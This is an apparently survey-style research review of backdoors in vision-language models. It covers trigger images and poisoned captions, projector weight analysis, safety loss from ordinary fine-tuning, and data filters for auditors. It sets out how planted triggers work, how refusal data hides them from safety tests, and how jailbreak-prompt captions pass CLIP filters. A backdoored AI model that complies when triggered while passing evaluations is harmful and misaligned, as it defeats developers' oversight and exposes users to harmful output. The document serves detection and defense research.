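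Removing more of the first layer's change lowered the harmless rate, which fell to 76 percent with five parts removed. This is possibly because fine-tuning had also trained the model to refuse when the trigger was absent, and the later parts store some of that behavior. Deleting the entire change from both layers would restore the untuned projector, with which the model answered most of the requests.

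*ProjLens* tested the reverse operation, adding parts of the change to the original projector, only on the refusal backdoor. Adding one part per layer had no effect, while adding three per layer restored the planted refusals 75.4 percent of the time. *ProjLens* also searched for individual projector units that respond mainly to the trigger, again only for this backdoor. The overall distributions of activity with and without the trigger were nearly the same. A few unusual units among thousands would barely change these distributions, so the result is stronger evidence against a large group of trigger units than against a small one.

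### A shared shift in the image vectors

The next step looks at the projector's output instead of its weights. For each picture, the researchers passed the encoder's vectors H through the poisoned projector and the original one and subtracted the results:

ΔE = f_poisoned(H) − f_original(H) ≈ σ₀ u₀ v₀ᵀ.

ΔE has one row for each of the 576 image vectors. The approximation keeps only the strongest part of ΔE, in which all the vectors move along a single direction, v₀, and the entries of u₀ give the relative distance each one moves.

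In the jailbreak model, v₀ was almost the same for every picture. The average similarity between triggered and untriggered pictures was 99.45, where 100 means identical directions. Poisoned training had therefore moved all image vectors the same way, with or without the trigger. For the refusal backdoor, *ProjLens* converted the shared direction into the words it makes more likely and found pieces of the planted refusal, such as "I" and "m". It does not report this conversion for the jailbreak, so we do not know whether the shared direction there represents compliance.

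The distance the projector moved an image vector correlated with the norm, or length, of the encoder's vector at above 0.95. *ProjLens* does not report this figure separately for each backdoor. It proposes that a trigger changes the norms of some image vectors, and therefore how far the projector pushes them toward the planted behavior. Untriggered pictures move in the same direction, but without activating the behavior.

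This account fits the data, but ordinary fine-tuning could produce much of the same pattern. A linear change to a layer moves a vector twice as far if the vector is twice as long, since ΔW(2x) = 2ΔWx. If the encoder's vectors also have a large component in common, almost any change to the weights will shift them in similar directions. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because u₀ always has length 1 and so describes how the shift is distributed within one picture, while the hypothesis also requires triggered pictures to differ from untriggered ones. A direct test would be to lengthen the vectors of an ordinary picture and check whether the planted behavior appears.

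*ProjLens* also trained a small classifier to recognize triggered pictures from the poisoned projector's output. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 98.2 percent for the oil-painting style and 19.4 percent for the failed 7-by-7 patch. *ProjLens* infers that a backdoor needs the projector to make the trigger distinguishable. That is plausible, but an oil painting probably already differs from a photograph in the encoder's output. Running the classifier on the original projector's output would show how much the poisoned training added.

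### What an auditor can learn from the weights

An auditor who has both a suspect model and the released model it was fine-tuned from can compare their weights part by part. A part whose weights are identical cannot contain anything planted by this fine-tuning, but it can still help activate a backdoor elsewhere. *Under the Skin* considers a language model that already contains a backdoor with a text trigger. An attacker can activate this backdoor with an image whose vectors imitate the trigger, without changing the vision encoder. Unchanged vision weights therefore don't show that the model is free of backdoors, and the comparison cannot reveal poisoning that was already in the released model.

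Researchers have tools for examining the language model's share of the change, but they developed them on text-only models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decompose the change in two matrices per layer and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. They record how closely the model's internal activity aligns with these directions during normal use, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range. Across nine setups with backdoors that unlock harmful answers, this method caught 93 to 100 percent of triggered inputs and falsely flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary ones. In one poisoned model, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

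This monitor needs no poisoned training data, but it can react only when someone uses the trigger. An auditor checking a model before release would therefore have to supply the trigger image. An auditor who has the training set could try running every image in it through the monitor. The monitor also does not cover the projector.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) instead translate the strongest directions into ranked lists of words, which requires no trigger. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with five different backdoors. Their best method ranked a word associated with the planted behavior in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

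The exception is the backdoor closest to ImgTrojan's purpose, in which a rare word makes the model comply with harmful requests. The method found refusal words in this model, but it also found them in a control that Petrowitsch and colleagues had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with only refusals as answers to harmful requests. After LoRA training, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. An auditor who finds them can conclude only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which ordinary safety training also does.

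The backdoors also made up a much larger share of the training data than ImgTrojan's. The compliance backdoor used 313 harmful requests with the trigger among 1,252 training examples, or 25 percent. The same lists might not expose 92 poisoned captions in 9,198, let alone one. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that no single method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor.

Researchers have tried to recover the trigger by ranking every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights respond to it. The trigger word often ranked near the top, but it ranked just as high in a control model that had been trained on the word without learning a backdoor. A photograph used as a trigger would not appear in this ranking, because it is not in the vocabulary. An auditor could rank candidate images in the same way, but the method has not been tested for this use.

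Someone with the weights can also use heatmaps that show which regions of a picture influence the reply. In *BackdoorVLM*, the heatmaps for the refusal backdoor concentrated sharply on a noise patch. They would probably help less when the whole picture is the trigger, because no part of it is out of place.

Output probabilities can give an earlier warning than finished replies. *ProjLens* measured the average probability per token of the planted text, using a geometric mean. On untriggered pictures, it rose from 17.4 to 72.4 percent in the jailbreak model, though the model's replies to them were almost always harmless. If the planted text had eight tokens, 72.4 percent per token would give the whole text a probability of only about 8 percent. Much of the rise may come from the model learning the fixed wording, which makes each word likely once the previous one is in place. To use this measure,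 an auditor would need to guess that wording and compare the result with a control model tuned on clean data.

Access to the model's weights is most useful once the auditor has a suspect image. The auditor can then restore the projector to its released version, rerun the attack, and do the same with blocks of the language model's layers. If the image stops triggering unsafe answers after one part is restored, that part is necessary for the attack. None of the selective-training experiments can establish this. The auditor should also send the same requests with unrelated images each time, because restoring a part can bring back refusals that fine-tuning had weakened for every image. Parts that were trained together may work badly when separated, so incoherent output does not count as stopping the attack.

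## Telling a planted trigger from safety lost to ordinary fine-tuning

A model that answers more harmful requests after fine-tuning may contain a planted trigger, or it may have lost some of its safety behavior from ordinary training on images or from harmful examples that have no trigger. An auditor who mistakes the second case for a backdoor will search for a trigger image that does not exist. Missing a planted trigger is more dangerous, because a model that has one can do better on standard safety tests than it did before the poisoning.

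### What visual tuning did to LLaVA's refusals

In 2024, Zong and colleagues published early evidence of safety loss without a trigger. They gave LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, the language model inside it, the same written requests without an image, so any difference came from changes to the language model's weights and not from a picture. They used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which Vicuna had seldom failed, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo.

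The table gives the percentage of requests that each 7-billion-parameter model answered, again counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with an instruction on how to begin | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, flagged data removed | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
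| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, flagged data removed | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |

Vicuna answered 19 of the 200 unsafe XSTest questions, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 53. The share of safe questions answered rose by almost the same amount, about 17 points. Visual tuning therefore seems to have made the model more willing to answer questions in general, not harmful ones in particular.

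Stronger safety training did not prevent the loss. Llama-2-Chat answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered 19 percent.

### Why removing harmful examples helped only partly

Llama Guard flagged 247 training examples, about 0.04 percent of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data. They include sexual material, insults to religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. Language models wrote much of the data, so such examples could have entered it without anyone intending harm. A jailbreak prompt in a dataset is therefore not proof of an attack, but one that appears in place of a caption is more suspicious because ordinary chatbot conversations would not explain it.

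Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained the models again. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 then answered 45 of the unsafe XSTest questions instead of 53, which undid about a quarter of the increase over Vicuna. At 13 billion parameters, Vicuna answered 11, LLaVA-1.5 answered 20 and the retrained model answered 13, so the removal undid most of the increase. But when AdvBench requests included an instruction on how to begin the response, the retrained 13-billion-parameter model still answered 63.5 percent, compared with Vicuna's 49.8 percent. The flagged examples clearly contribute to the loss of safety, but how much varies from test to test, and each figure comes from a single training run.

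The recovery was incomplete for at least two likely reasons. First, Llama Guard misses some harmful text, so the "clean" dataset probably still contained some. Second, nearly all the remaining examples show the model following an instruction and hardly any show it refusing, an imbalance that removing harmful examples doesn't correct.

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the original data, with 31.0 against 26.5 percent on the unsafe XSTest questions. This is surprising because LoRA changes fewer parameters, which might be expected to preserve more of what the model knew. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data, and so picked up more from the few harmful examples. The gap nearly disappeared in models retrained without those examples, which supports this explanation. The same sensitivity could make poisoned pairs more effective. Tao and colleagues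 used LoRA and list this as a limitation, so full fine-tuning might need a different number of pairs.

### Forgetting or a habit of answering

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, tested whether the loss of safety extends beyond one family of models. They compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the corresponding language models. They asked each model 40 questions about prohibited subjects, both alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts. The vision-language models received every prompt twice, once with a blank white image and once with a related picture. The researchers labeled all 1,800 replies by hand as refusals, harmful, neutral or not applicable. Their agreement on a sample of 100 replies was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674).

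All three vision-language models gave harmful replies more often than the language models they were built on. For LLaVA, the reported increases were 27.5 percent with jailbreak prompts and 6 percent without them, apparently in percentage points. With a jailbreak prompt, a blank image also led to more harmful replies than a related picture. Nobody is known to have planted a trigger in these models, so a higher rate of harmful replies with one image than with another is not enough to show that a model has a planted trigger.

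Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the models probably forgot how to respond to harmful requests while learning to use images, but they did not test this hypothesis. Alternatively, the models may still be able to recognize harmful requests but have learned to answer anything that comes with an image.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, found evidence for this alternative. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, all unrelated to safety, and replaced one answer in each with a short refusal. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on these conversations mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples. On MM-SafetyBench, where the picture supplies part of a harmful request, the attack success rate fell from 96.37 to 5.60 percent.

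The new data contained nothing about which requests are harmful. If the model had forgotten how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it should have learned to refuse at random about 29 percent of the time, because 2,000 of the 7,000 examples were refusals. Harmful requests would then have succeeded about 70 percent of the time, and scores on ordinary visual questions would have dropped sharply. Instead, the model refused most harmful requests, and its score on one visual question-answering test rose only from 55.10 to 55.92 percent. The model seems to have kept its knowledge of which requests are harmful through visual tuning, but not used it because of a habit of complying.

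This evidence has limits. The fine-tuned model also refused about 12 percent of one set of ordinary instructions. Its refusal rate on unsafe text-only questions rose much less, from 75.5 to 82.0 percent. The researchers measured attack success by searching responses for refusal phrases, and Llama Guard gave lower success rates because it did not classify some of the sensitive topics as harmful.

When the researchers added the same kind of refusals to LLaVA's full tuning data, at 2 percent of its size, MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded 58.9 percent of the time. The effect was much weaker than in the smaller experiment, even though there were more than 13,000 refusals, over six times as many. A general habit of answering may therefore depend on the proportion of refusals in the data, whereas the success of a planted trigger depends more on the number of poisoned examples. The two experiments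 also used different starting models and training procedures, so they do not isolate the effect of proportion.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several further explanations from research on text-only models. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of a reply, or it may rely on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb. A model may also drift back toward its behavior before safety training, because it learned from far more data at that earlier stage.

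### Resemblance to harmful data and a weaker refusal signal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety behavior when that data resembles harmful data. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested this on models that take speech instead of images. They ranked harmless spoken questions by how close each was to a set of harmful requests in an encoder's embedding space, then fine-tuned the models on the closest ones.

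Training one model, Kimi-Audio, on the quarter of the data nearest in meaning to harmful requests raised the share of such requests it answered from 4.62 to 87.12 percent. The share was 5.38 percent after training on a random quarter of the same data, 2.88 percent after a random half, and 32.69 percent after a random three quarters. Another model, Audio Flamingo 3, became safer after training on the recordings that sounded most like the harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on the model and the data.

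Roh and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the language model. At each layer, they averaged the internal activity for requests the original model had refused, subtracted the average for those it had answered, and scaled the result to length 1. If this direction is r and the activity for a new request is h, the refusal signal is

p = h · r.

After Audio Flamingo 3 was fine-tuned on speech, the signal collapsed in layers 20 to 26 of its language model, while the frozen speech encoder stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the model still detects harmful content but no longer refuses it.

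In another test, a written safety instruction brought harmful answers on AdvBench close to zero without further training. This result supports the view that the language model still recognizes harm, which the unchanged encoder does not show. The signal was measured less reliably for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the original model had answered only one of 520 requests, leaving a single example on one side of the subtraction. LLaVA-1.5 also has a frozen encoder, so its refusals could weaken in the same way, but this experiment did not include vision-language models.

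Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that safety loss depends mainly on whether training replaces a refusal with an answer, even when the request is harmless. They altered harmless instructions so that a text-only, 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially refused most of them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers. After training, the model answered 5 percent of harmful requests if the words that caused the refusals had always appeared in the same place and 69 percent if they had been scattered, although it had initially refused both sets of instructions about equally often. Ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect.

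These results, from one run per condition, help explain the difference between a planted trigger and a general loss of safety. A trigger image gives the model a cue in a fixed place, so the model can learn when to answer without changing how it treats other requests. When the training data contains no cue that separates requests to answer from requests to refuse, the change is more likely to spread to other requests.

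### When fine-tuning seems to make a model safer

Fine-tuning on clean data does not appear to have weakened safety in ImgTrojan's control model. According to ChatGPT's labels, the control answered 8.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 21.6 percent for the untuned model. It was trained on image descriptions, which would not be expected to teach it to refuse.

The control may have learned to describe pictures instead of addressing requests, since fine-tuning raised its caption scores and lowered its question-answering score. The judge counts such a description as safe because it is harmless, but the model has not refused the request, and a user might still get a harmful answer by rewording it.

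Another of Tao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. In the one-turn attack, the model poisoned with the fiction prompt gave harmful answers only 0.4 percent of the time before further tuning. After tuning on ordinary instructions, its BLEU score fell from 6.47 to 2.52 and its rate of harmful answers rose to 28.4 percent. The model seems to have returned to answering requests as its tendency to write captions weakened. The model poisoned with the reversal prompt does not show this pattern, since its rate of harmful answers fell from 20.3 to 18.9 percent.

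The drop could also come from ChatGPT's labeling errors, since Llama Guard found almost no harmful replies from the untuned model. Sorting the control's replies into refusals, picture descriptions and harmful answers would settle the question. Pantazopoulos and colleagues' labels make most of these distinctions, and an auditor can use a similar scheme on any model whose harmful answers have become rarer. Until someone sorts the ImgTrojan control's replies this way, 8.8 percent is a usable baseline for harmful output but weak evidence of better safety.

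### Harmful examples without a trigger

Harmful training data can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) collected about 1,800 pairs of face photographs and questions, with answers that expressed racial stereotypes. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples, then tested it on 250 ordinary questions about everyday pictures, unrelated to the faces.

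An automated judge scored each reply from 0 (no sign of misbehavior) to 100 (the most extreme misbehavior). The original model scored 1.4, rising to 39.1 when 10 percent of the training data was harmful and 70.7 when all of it was. If the total stayed at 1,500 training examples, 150 harmful ones were enough to produce more than half of the full effect. The harmful behavior appeared with ordinary pictures, so it needed no trigger image.

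These scores measure how bad the replies were, not how many were harmful. The test questions were also not harmful requests, so the scores are not attack success rates. Gulati and Raval generated three replies to each question, kept the worst score, and averaged these scores over the questions. The average shows how badly the model may behave over a few attempts, but exaggerates how badly it typically behaves.

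If a model's replies score 90 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its average score is 27, but its average worst-of-three score is about 59, because the chance of at least one bad reply in three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In the experiment, averaging all three replies reduced the score for fully harmful data from 70.7 to 55.2. The original model's 1.4 is also a worst-of-three score, so comparing it with 70.7 is fair even though this scoring method produces high numbers.

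The result for 10 percent needs confirmation. The paper gives the same score and error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for another model trained entirely on harmful data but with a much smaller LoRA update. Two different runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so one of the figures may have been copied by mistake.

On 150 text-only prompts, the model trained entirely on harmful data scored 41.2, compared with 70.7 on questions with pictures. With the smallest LoRA update, the score with pictures was 39.1, but the text-only score was 1.2, about the same as the original model's, so a text-only safety test would have missed the change. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the judge's instructions treat misdescribing a picture as a sign of misalignment, an error that cannot occur without a picture. The two sets of questions also differ.

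Another possible reason is that every harmful training example contained an image. The model may have learned to misbehave whenever any image is present, which would make images a broad accidental trigger. An auditor who tested the model only with a suspect image and with no image would see a large difference in behavior and might conclude that someone had planted that image as a trigger. Testing unrelated images as well would correct the mistake, because they would produce the same harmful behavior.

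### How better test results can hide a trigger

Fine-tuning that plants a trigger can improve a model's results on ordinary safety tests. In *BackdoorVLM*, training with the poisoned examples cut harmful compliance on prompts without the trigger image from 35.6 to 0.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 7.5 to 0.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer who tested either model before and after fine-tuning, without the trigger image, would conclude that it had become much safer.

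*ProjLens* reports a similar change in a model whose trigger is an oil-painting style. On untriggered pictures, the share of harmless replies rose from 25.0 to 99.2 percent. The average per-token probability of the intended normal reply rose from 9.7 to 76.3 percent, so training had taught the model the safe replies as well as the unsafe ones.

In *BackdoorVLM*, the improvement comes from the refusal examples that accompany the poison, while *ProjLens* attributes it to the clean part of its data. Refusals alone can have such an effect. In an experiment by Wang, Guan and colleagues, they cut attack success from 96 to 6 percent without a planted trigger.

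A simple calculation shows why the model must notice the trigger for this to work. Suppose the data answers a harmful request n times and refuses it m times, and let p be the probability that the model complies. If the model cannot detect the trigger, it has to use the same p for both sets of examples. Treating each reply as a single choice, the loss is

L = −n log p − m log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = n / (n + m). With equal numbers, the model would comply half the time whether or not the trigger is present. If it can detect the trigger, it can comply whenever the trigger appears and refuse otherwise, and both terms approach zero.

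The failed triggers in *BackdoorVLM* roughly follow this pattern. When the trigger was the small noise patch or the faint wave and the poison ratio was 1 percent, LLaVA complied with 26 to 28 percent of requests that didn't contain the trigger. Qwen2.5-VL complied with 13 to 15 percent, about twice its original rate. A failed attempt to plant a trigger can therefore make a model less safe for everyone, and in tests this would look like ordinary safety loss.

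*BackdoorVLM* bases its zeros only on the opening words of each reply, and neither study includes a control model fine-tuned on clean data. Other tests may also reveal a side effect, such as the jailbreak model's lower POPE score in *ProjLens*, but a developer who saw this drop would probably suspect a problem with the fine-tuning rather than a planted trigger.

ImgTrojan's original design contains no refusals to disguise the attack, but its ordinary captions may do so if they train the model to describe pictures instead of answering requests.

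### The three routes compared

The effect sizes in this table come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful examples without a trigger | Planted trigger image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger needed | No | No | Yes |
| Size of effect | LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% of unsafe XSTest questions, against 9.5% for Vicuna; some other models became safer | Gemma 3 4B scored 39.1 or 70.7 out of 100 for misalignment, against 1.4 originally | Nearly 100% of harmful requests answered with the trigger in the strongest tests, and 0% without it |
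| Visibility in standard tests | Usually visible in tests with harmful requests, unless the model has learned to describe pictures instead | Visible in tests with images, but text-only tests may miss it | Not visible without the trigger image, and results may improve |
| Data needed | No harmful examples; LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 tuning examples | About 150 of 1,500 examples for the smaller effect | One caption among 9,198 images in one successful run, or about 200 compliant examples plus refusals alongside 20,000 clean ones |

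An increase in harmful answers on a standard test is better evidence of general safety loss than of a working trigger, since a trigger that works as intended would not cause that increase. A better score on the same test is not evidence that the model has no trigger. The same dataset can cause both problems, since its ordinary examples might weaken refusals for every image while a single poisoned pair plants a trigger.

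### Diagnosing a model that has become less safe

Suppose a developer fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 examples from a shared dataset, each with a different image. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 20 of 200 harmful requests that came with an unrelated photograph. It now answers 54, or 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but the steps apply to a real audit.

The auditor first sends the same 200 requests with no image, with a blank image and with several other photographs not in the training data. People read a sample of the replies to check the judge and separate refusals from picture descriptions. If the model answers about 50 requests in every condition, it has lost safety behavior even without a trigger, and a single trigger image cannot explain the increase. If it answers many requests with every picture but few with text alone, it may resemble Gulati and Raval's model, and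 the auditor should look for harmful examples in the image data.

To find the cause, the auditor next runs a classifier such as Llama Guard on the dataset, removes the examples it flags and retrains the model. If the count falls from 54 to 44, the flagged examples probably account for some of the loss, but the drop could also be chance. A second training run with a different random order would show how much the count varies. The remaining loss may come from harmful examples that the classifier missed or from a habit of answering. Training the same model on a similar dataset from a trusted source would show whether this kind of data normally has such an effect.

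None of this rules out a trigger. To look for one, the auditor can test the model on every image in the training set. Asking the model to describe each image would probably expose only a planted jailbreak prompt, so the auditor also has to send harmful requests with each image.

The general loss makes this search harder. Suppose the auditor sends five requests with each of the 20,000 images and keeps every image that draws at least three harmful answers. A trigger image that works 60 percent of the time would pass this cutoff with a probability of 68 percent. But an ordinary image, with a harmful-answer rate of 27 percent, would pass with a probability of nearly 13 percent, so the search would produce about 2,500 false alarms. Sending 20 more requests with each remaining image, and keeping those with at least ten harmful answers, would reduce the false alarms to about 60. (These estimates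 treat replies as independent. In practice some requests are easier than others, so the auditor should use the same requests for every image.)

If the model answered only 1 percent of harmful requests with ordinary images, the first round would usually produce no false alarms. The refusal examples that hide a trigger from standard tests would therefore make the trigger easier to find in this search.

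For any image that remains, the auditor removes all of its examples from the dataset and trains a control. Suppose the original fine-tuned model answers 170 of the 200 requests with the suspect image and 54 with other images, while the control answers 50 in both conditions. As percentages, the effect of the suspect examples is

(85 − 27) − (25 − 25) = 58 points.

This would be strong evidence of a planted trigger. It would also show that the general loss of safety has another cause, because the control still answers a quarter of the requests whatever image accompanies them.

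The search works only if the auditor has the trigger image. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data, and if the dataset was distributed as links, those links may no longer lead to the pictures the developer used. If the auditor tries 1,000 random photographs instead and none disables the model's safety behavior, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar photographs would do so. That is useful evidence against a trigger that many pictures share, such as a common object, but almost no evidence against a backdoor that responds to one particular photograph.

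## Screening image–caption data before training

A developer who removes the poisoned pairs before training does not have to search for a trigger image afterward. Tao and colleagues assume that developers will not filter their data for maximum safety, because doing so takes too much computing. But many developers run filters that take less computing to discard captions that don't fit their pictures, and these might also catch a jailbreak prompt used as a caption. To judge any filter, we need its recall (the share of poisoned examples it removes) and its false-positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes).

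### CLIP similarity and the 0.3 threshold

CLIP can turn a picture and a text into two vectors, u and v, that can be compared directly. The usual filter computes their cosine similarity,

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and discards the pair if s is below a threshold, commonly 0.3. Accurate captions often score only around 0.3, so small changes in s can decide whether a pair stays.

Tao and colleagues tested this filter on captions made by putting the jailbreak prompt in front of each picture's original caption. Of these image–caption pairs, 78.07 percent passed the filter's score threshold. Adding the prompt lowered the score by 0.028 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038, so the score probably rose for some pairs.

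The researchers do not report how many of the original pairs passed, so we can't tell how many clean pairs the filter would remove. Some of the 22 percent that failed might have failed even without the prompt.

The mixed captions were also much less effective than those used for ImgTrojan's main results. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the original caption beside the jailbreak prompt cut the reversal prompt's attack success rate from 83.5 percent to 48.6 or 17.1 percent, depending on the order of the two. The fiction prompt's rate fell from 28.1 percent to 22.0 or 3.7 percent.

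Judging by the researchers' description, the order they filtered is the one that scored 17.1 and 3.7 percent. The untuned model answered 21.6 percent of plain harmful requests and the clean-tuned control 8.8 percent, so this version of the attack may have had little effect. ImgTrojan's best results for stealth and for success therefore come from different datasets.

Tao and colleagues give no filter result for captions made up only of the jailbreak prompt. Such text doesn't describe the picture, so CLIP should give it a lower score. A comparison of filters in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) supports this indirectly. One of the attacks tested, Targeted Poisoning, pairs chosen images with text for the wrong class. A CLIP filter that dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 5 percent of pairs removed all of this poison, along with 4.8 percent of the clean pairs. The same kind of filter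 removed none of the poison from Shadowcast, whose texts are plausible descriptions.

A developer could score each sentence of a long caption separately against its image. This should make it easier to find unrelated passages in otherwise accurate captions, but it would also flag harmless sentences about mood or background that describe no visible object.

### Why overlapping scores do not settle the matter

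Tao and colleagues also measured the toxicity of mixed captions with a reward model, a network trained to predict which text people would prefer. Clean captions scored between −2.55 and 7.73, captions with the fiction prompt between −2.96 and 1.54, and those with the reversal prompt between −4.10 and 0.11. Because some poisoned captions scored within the clean range, the researchers conclude that current models might not detect all of them.

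The ranges overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. But each range depends only on its highest and lowest captions, so the overlap doesn't measure how good the detector is. A single strange caption among thousands of clean ones could account for the −2.55.

A useful test would set a threshold and count both the poisoned captions it misses and the clean captions it discards. Discarding every caption that scored 0.11 or less would have removed all the tested captions with the reversal prompt, but the researchers do not report what share of clean captions scored that low. If there were about 9,000 clean captions and their scores followed a bell curve with the reported range, the mean would be about 2.6 and the standard deviation about 1.3. The filter would then discard roughly 3 percent of clean captions, which many developers would accept. Catching every caption with the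 fiction prompt would require a threshold of 1.54 and would discard about 22 percent of clean captions. The true percentages could be much lower or higher, since the real scores may not follow a bell curve.

### Reading the text itself

Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard suit the direct design in *BackdoorVLM* because its poisoned examples contain explicit harmful requests and compliant answers. The benchmark does not test whether classifiers detect its poison, but the miss rate can be roughly estimated from Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges, in which Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of 48 harmful replies. At that rate, it would miss about 12 of the 200 compliant examples. If those 12 stayed in a dataset of 20,000, the attack would succeed about 17 percent of the time, according to Souly and colleagues' formula for a text-only Llama model. A whole-image trigger may need fewer examples than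 their text trigger, so the remaining risk could be higher.

The classifier should check both the request and the answer. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor for text-only models in which the poisoned answers contain nothing harmful, so a filter that checks only answers would miss them. The requests are still harmful, so a filter that checks them could flag the examples. But discarding every example with a harmful request would also discard genuine safety data, in which the model refuses. A developer can avoid this by removing only the examples in which the answer complies with the request.

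Safety classifiers are less suited to detecting ImgTrojan's original captions, which contain no harmful requests or answers. Llama Guard flagged some jailbreak prompts among the 247 suspicious examples in LLaVA's data, so it may catch one planted by an attacker. However, the fiction prompt mentions no dangerous subject, so the classifier has little to flag.

An instruction detector, which looks for text that tells a language model what to do, suits this design better and can work even when the prompt appears only once. The detector should read only the responses to requests for a description, because ordinary user messages are full of instructions. It will raise false alarms on captions that transcribe a poster, a recipe or a screenshot of a chatbot. Tao and colleagues took their prompts from a public website, so comparing captions with public collections of jailbreak prompts would also have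 found them. That comparison is very easy to run but misses prompts that aren't in the collections. Neither check will find much in the direct design, because it uses no jailbreak prompt.

Repetition checks can help with both designs. Searching for identical captions should raise few false alarms among long, individually written descriptions like ImgTrojan's, but it would raise many more in web data, where unrelated pictures often share short captions. The direct design repeats the image and the opening words of the answers. Neither repetition is suspicious by itself, since question-answering datasets often reuse images and chatbots often reuse openings.

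Li and colleagues measure repetition more generally. For each example, they calculate what share of the dataset contains each short span of its text, then record the largest share. A span from one of ImgTrojan's 92 identical captions would score at least 1 percent, but wording from a prompt that appears only once would score the same as any other unique phrase. Stock openings such as "the image shows" can score much higher than either, so frequency alone is not enough to identify poisoned examples.

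The researchers tested this measure on five attacks, with the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean examples. It caught all the poisoned examples from an attack whose trigger is a word in the text, 58 percent from an attack that repeats a target phrase, and at most 2 percent from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which link one concept to another.

### Comparing each pair with its neighbors

A caption can also look out of place beside the captions of similar pictures. TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues developed, finds the k pictures most similar to picture i and computes

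S(i) = (1/k) × Σⱼ (tᵢ · tⱼ),

where tᵢ is the CLIP vector for the caption of picture i, the tⱼ are the vectors for its neighbors' captions, and all vectors have length 1. With k = 10, a photograph of a dog on a beach is compared with ten similar photographs. Their captions probably mention dogs or sand, so a jailbreak prompt should get a low score.

In principle this works even for a single poisoned pair, because its neighbors are clean. If 92 of 9,198 pictures were poisoned at random, a picture's ten neighbors would include only 0.1 poisoned ones on average. Unusual but accurate captions would also score low.

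TraceGuard combines this score with five others, including text repetition and the effect of deleting a span of text. It ranks the examples in several ways and finds those near the top of several rankings. It then checks whether they share uncommon phrases or differ clearly from the rest on another score, and determines how many to remove. It does not require knowing the poison ratio or training the vision-language model.

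Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on 19 attacks, which did not include ImgTrojan. The other filters were the CLIP filter, VDC, and one from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether the text fits the picture, and the 2025 filter finds outliers by measuring how closely other examples surround each example. The table gives averages over the nine attacks that poison the fine-tuning of vision-language models.

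| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 22.7% | 15.3% |
| Outlier filter | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| TraceGuard | 97.9% | 6.3% |

Across all 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The CLIP filter and VDC scored low, but many of these attacks use plausible text, so the two methods might still catch ImgTrojan. VDC in particular should detect a caption that doesn't describe its picture at all.

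Results for one filter can differ sharply between studies. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that removing the 1 percent of examples its method ranked most suspicious defeated a patch trigger. In Li and colleagues' test, the same method caught only 4.8 percent of the poisoned examples in a patch attack. The two studies differ in data and setup, so a developer cannot assume a published recall will hold on another dataset.

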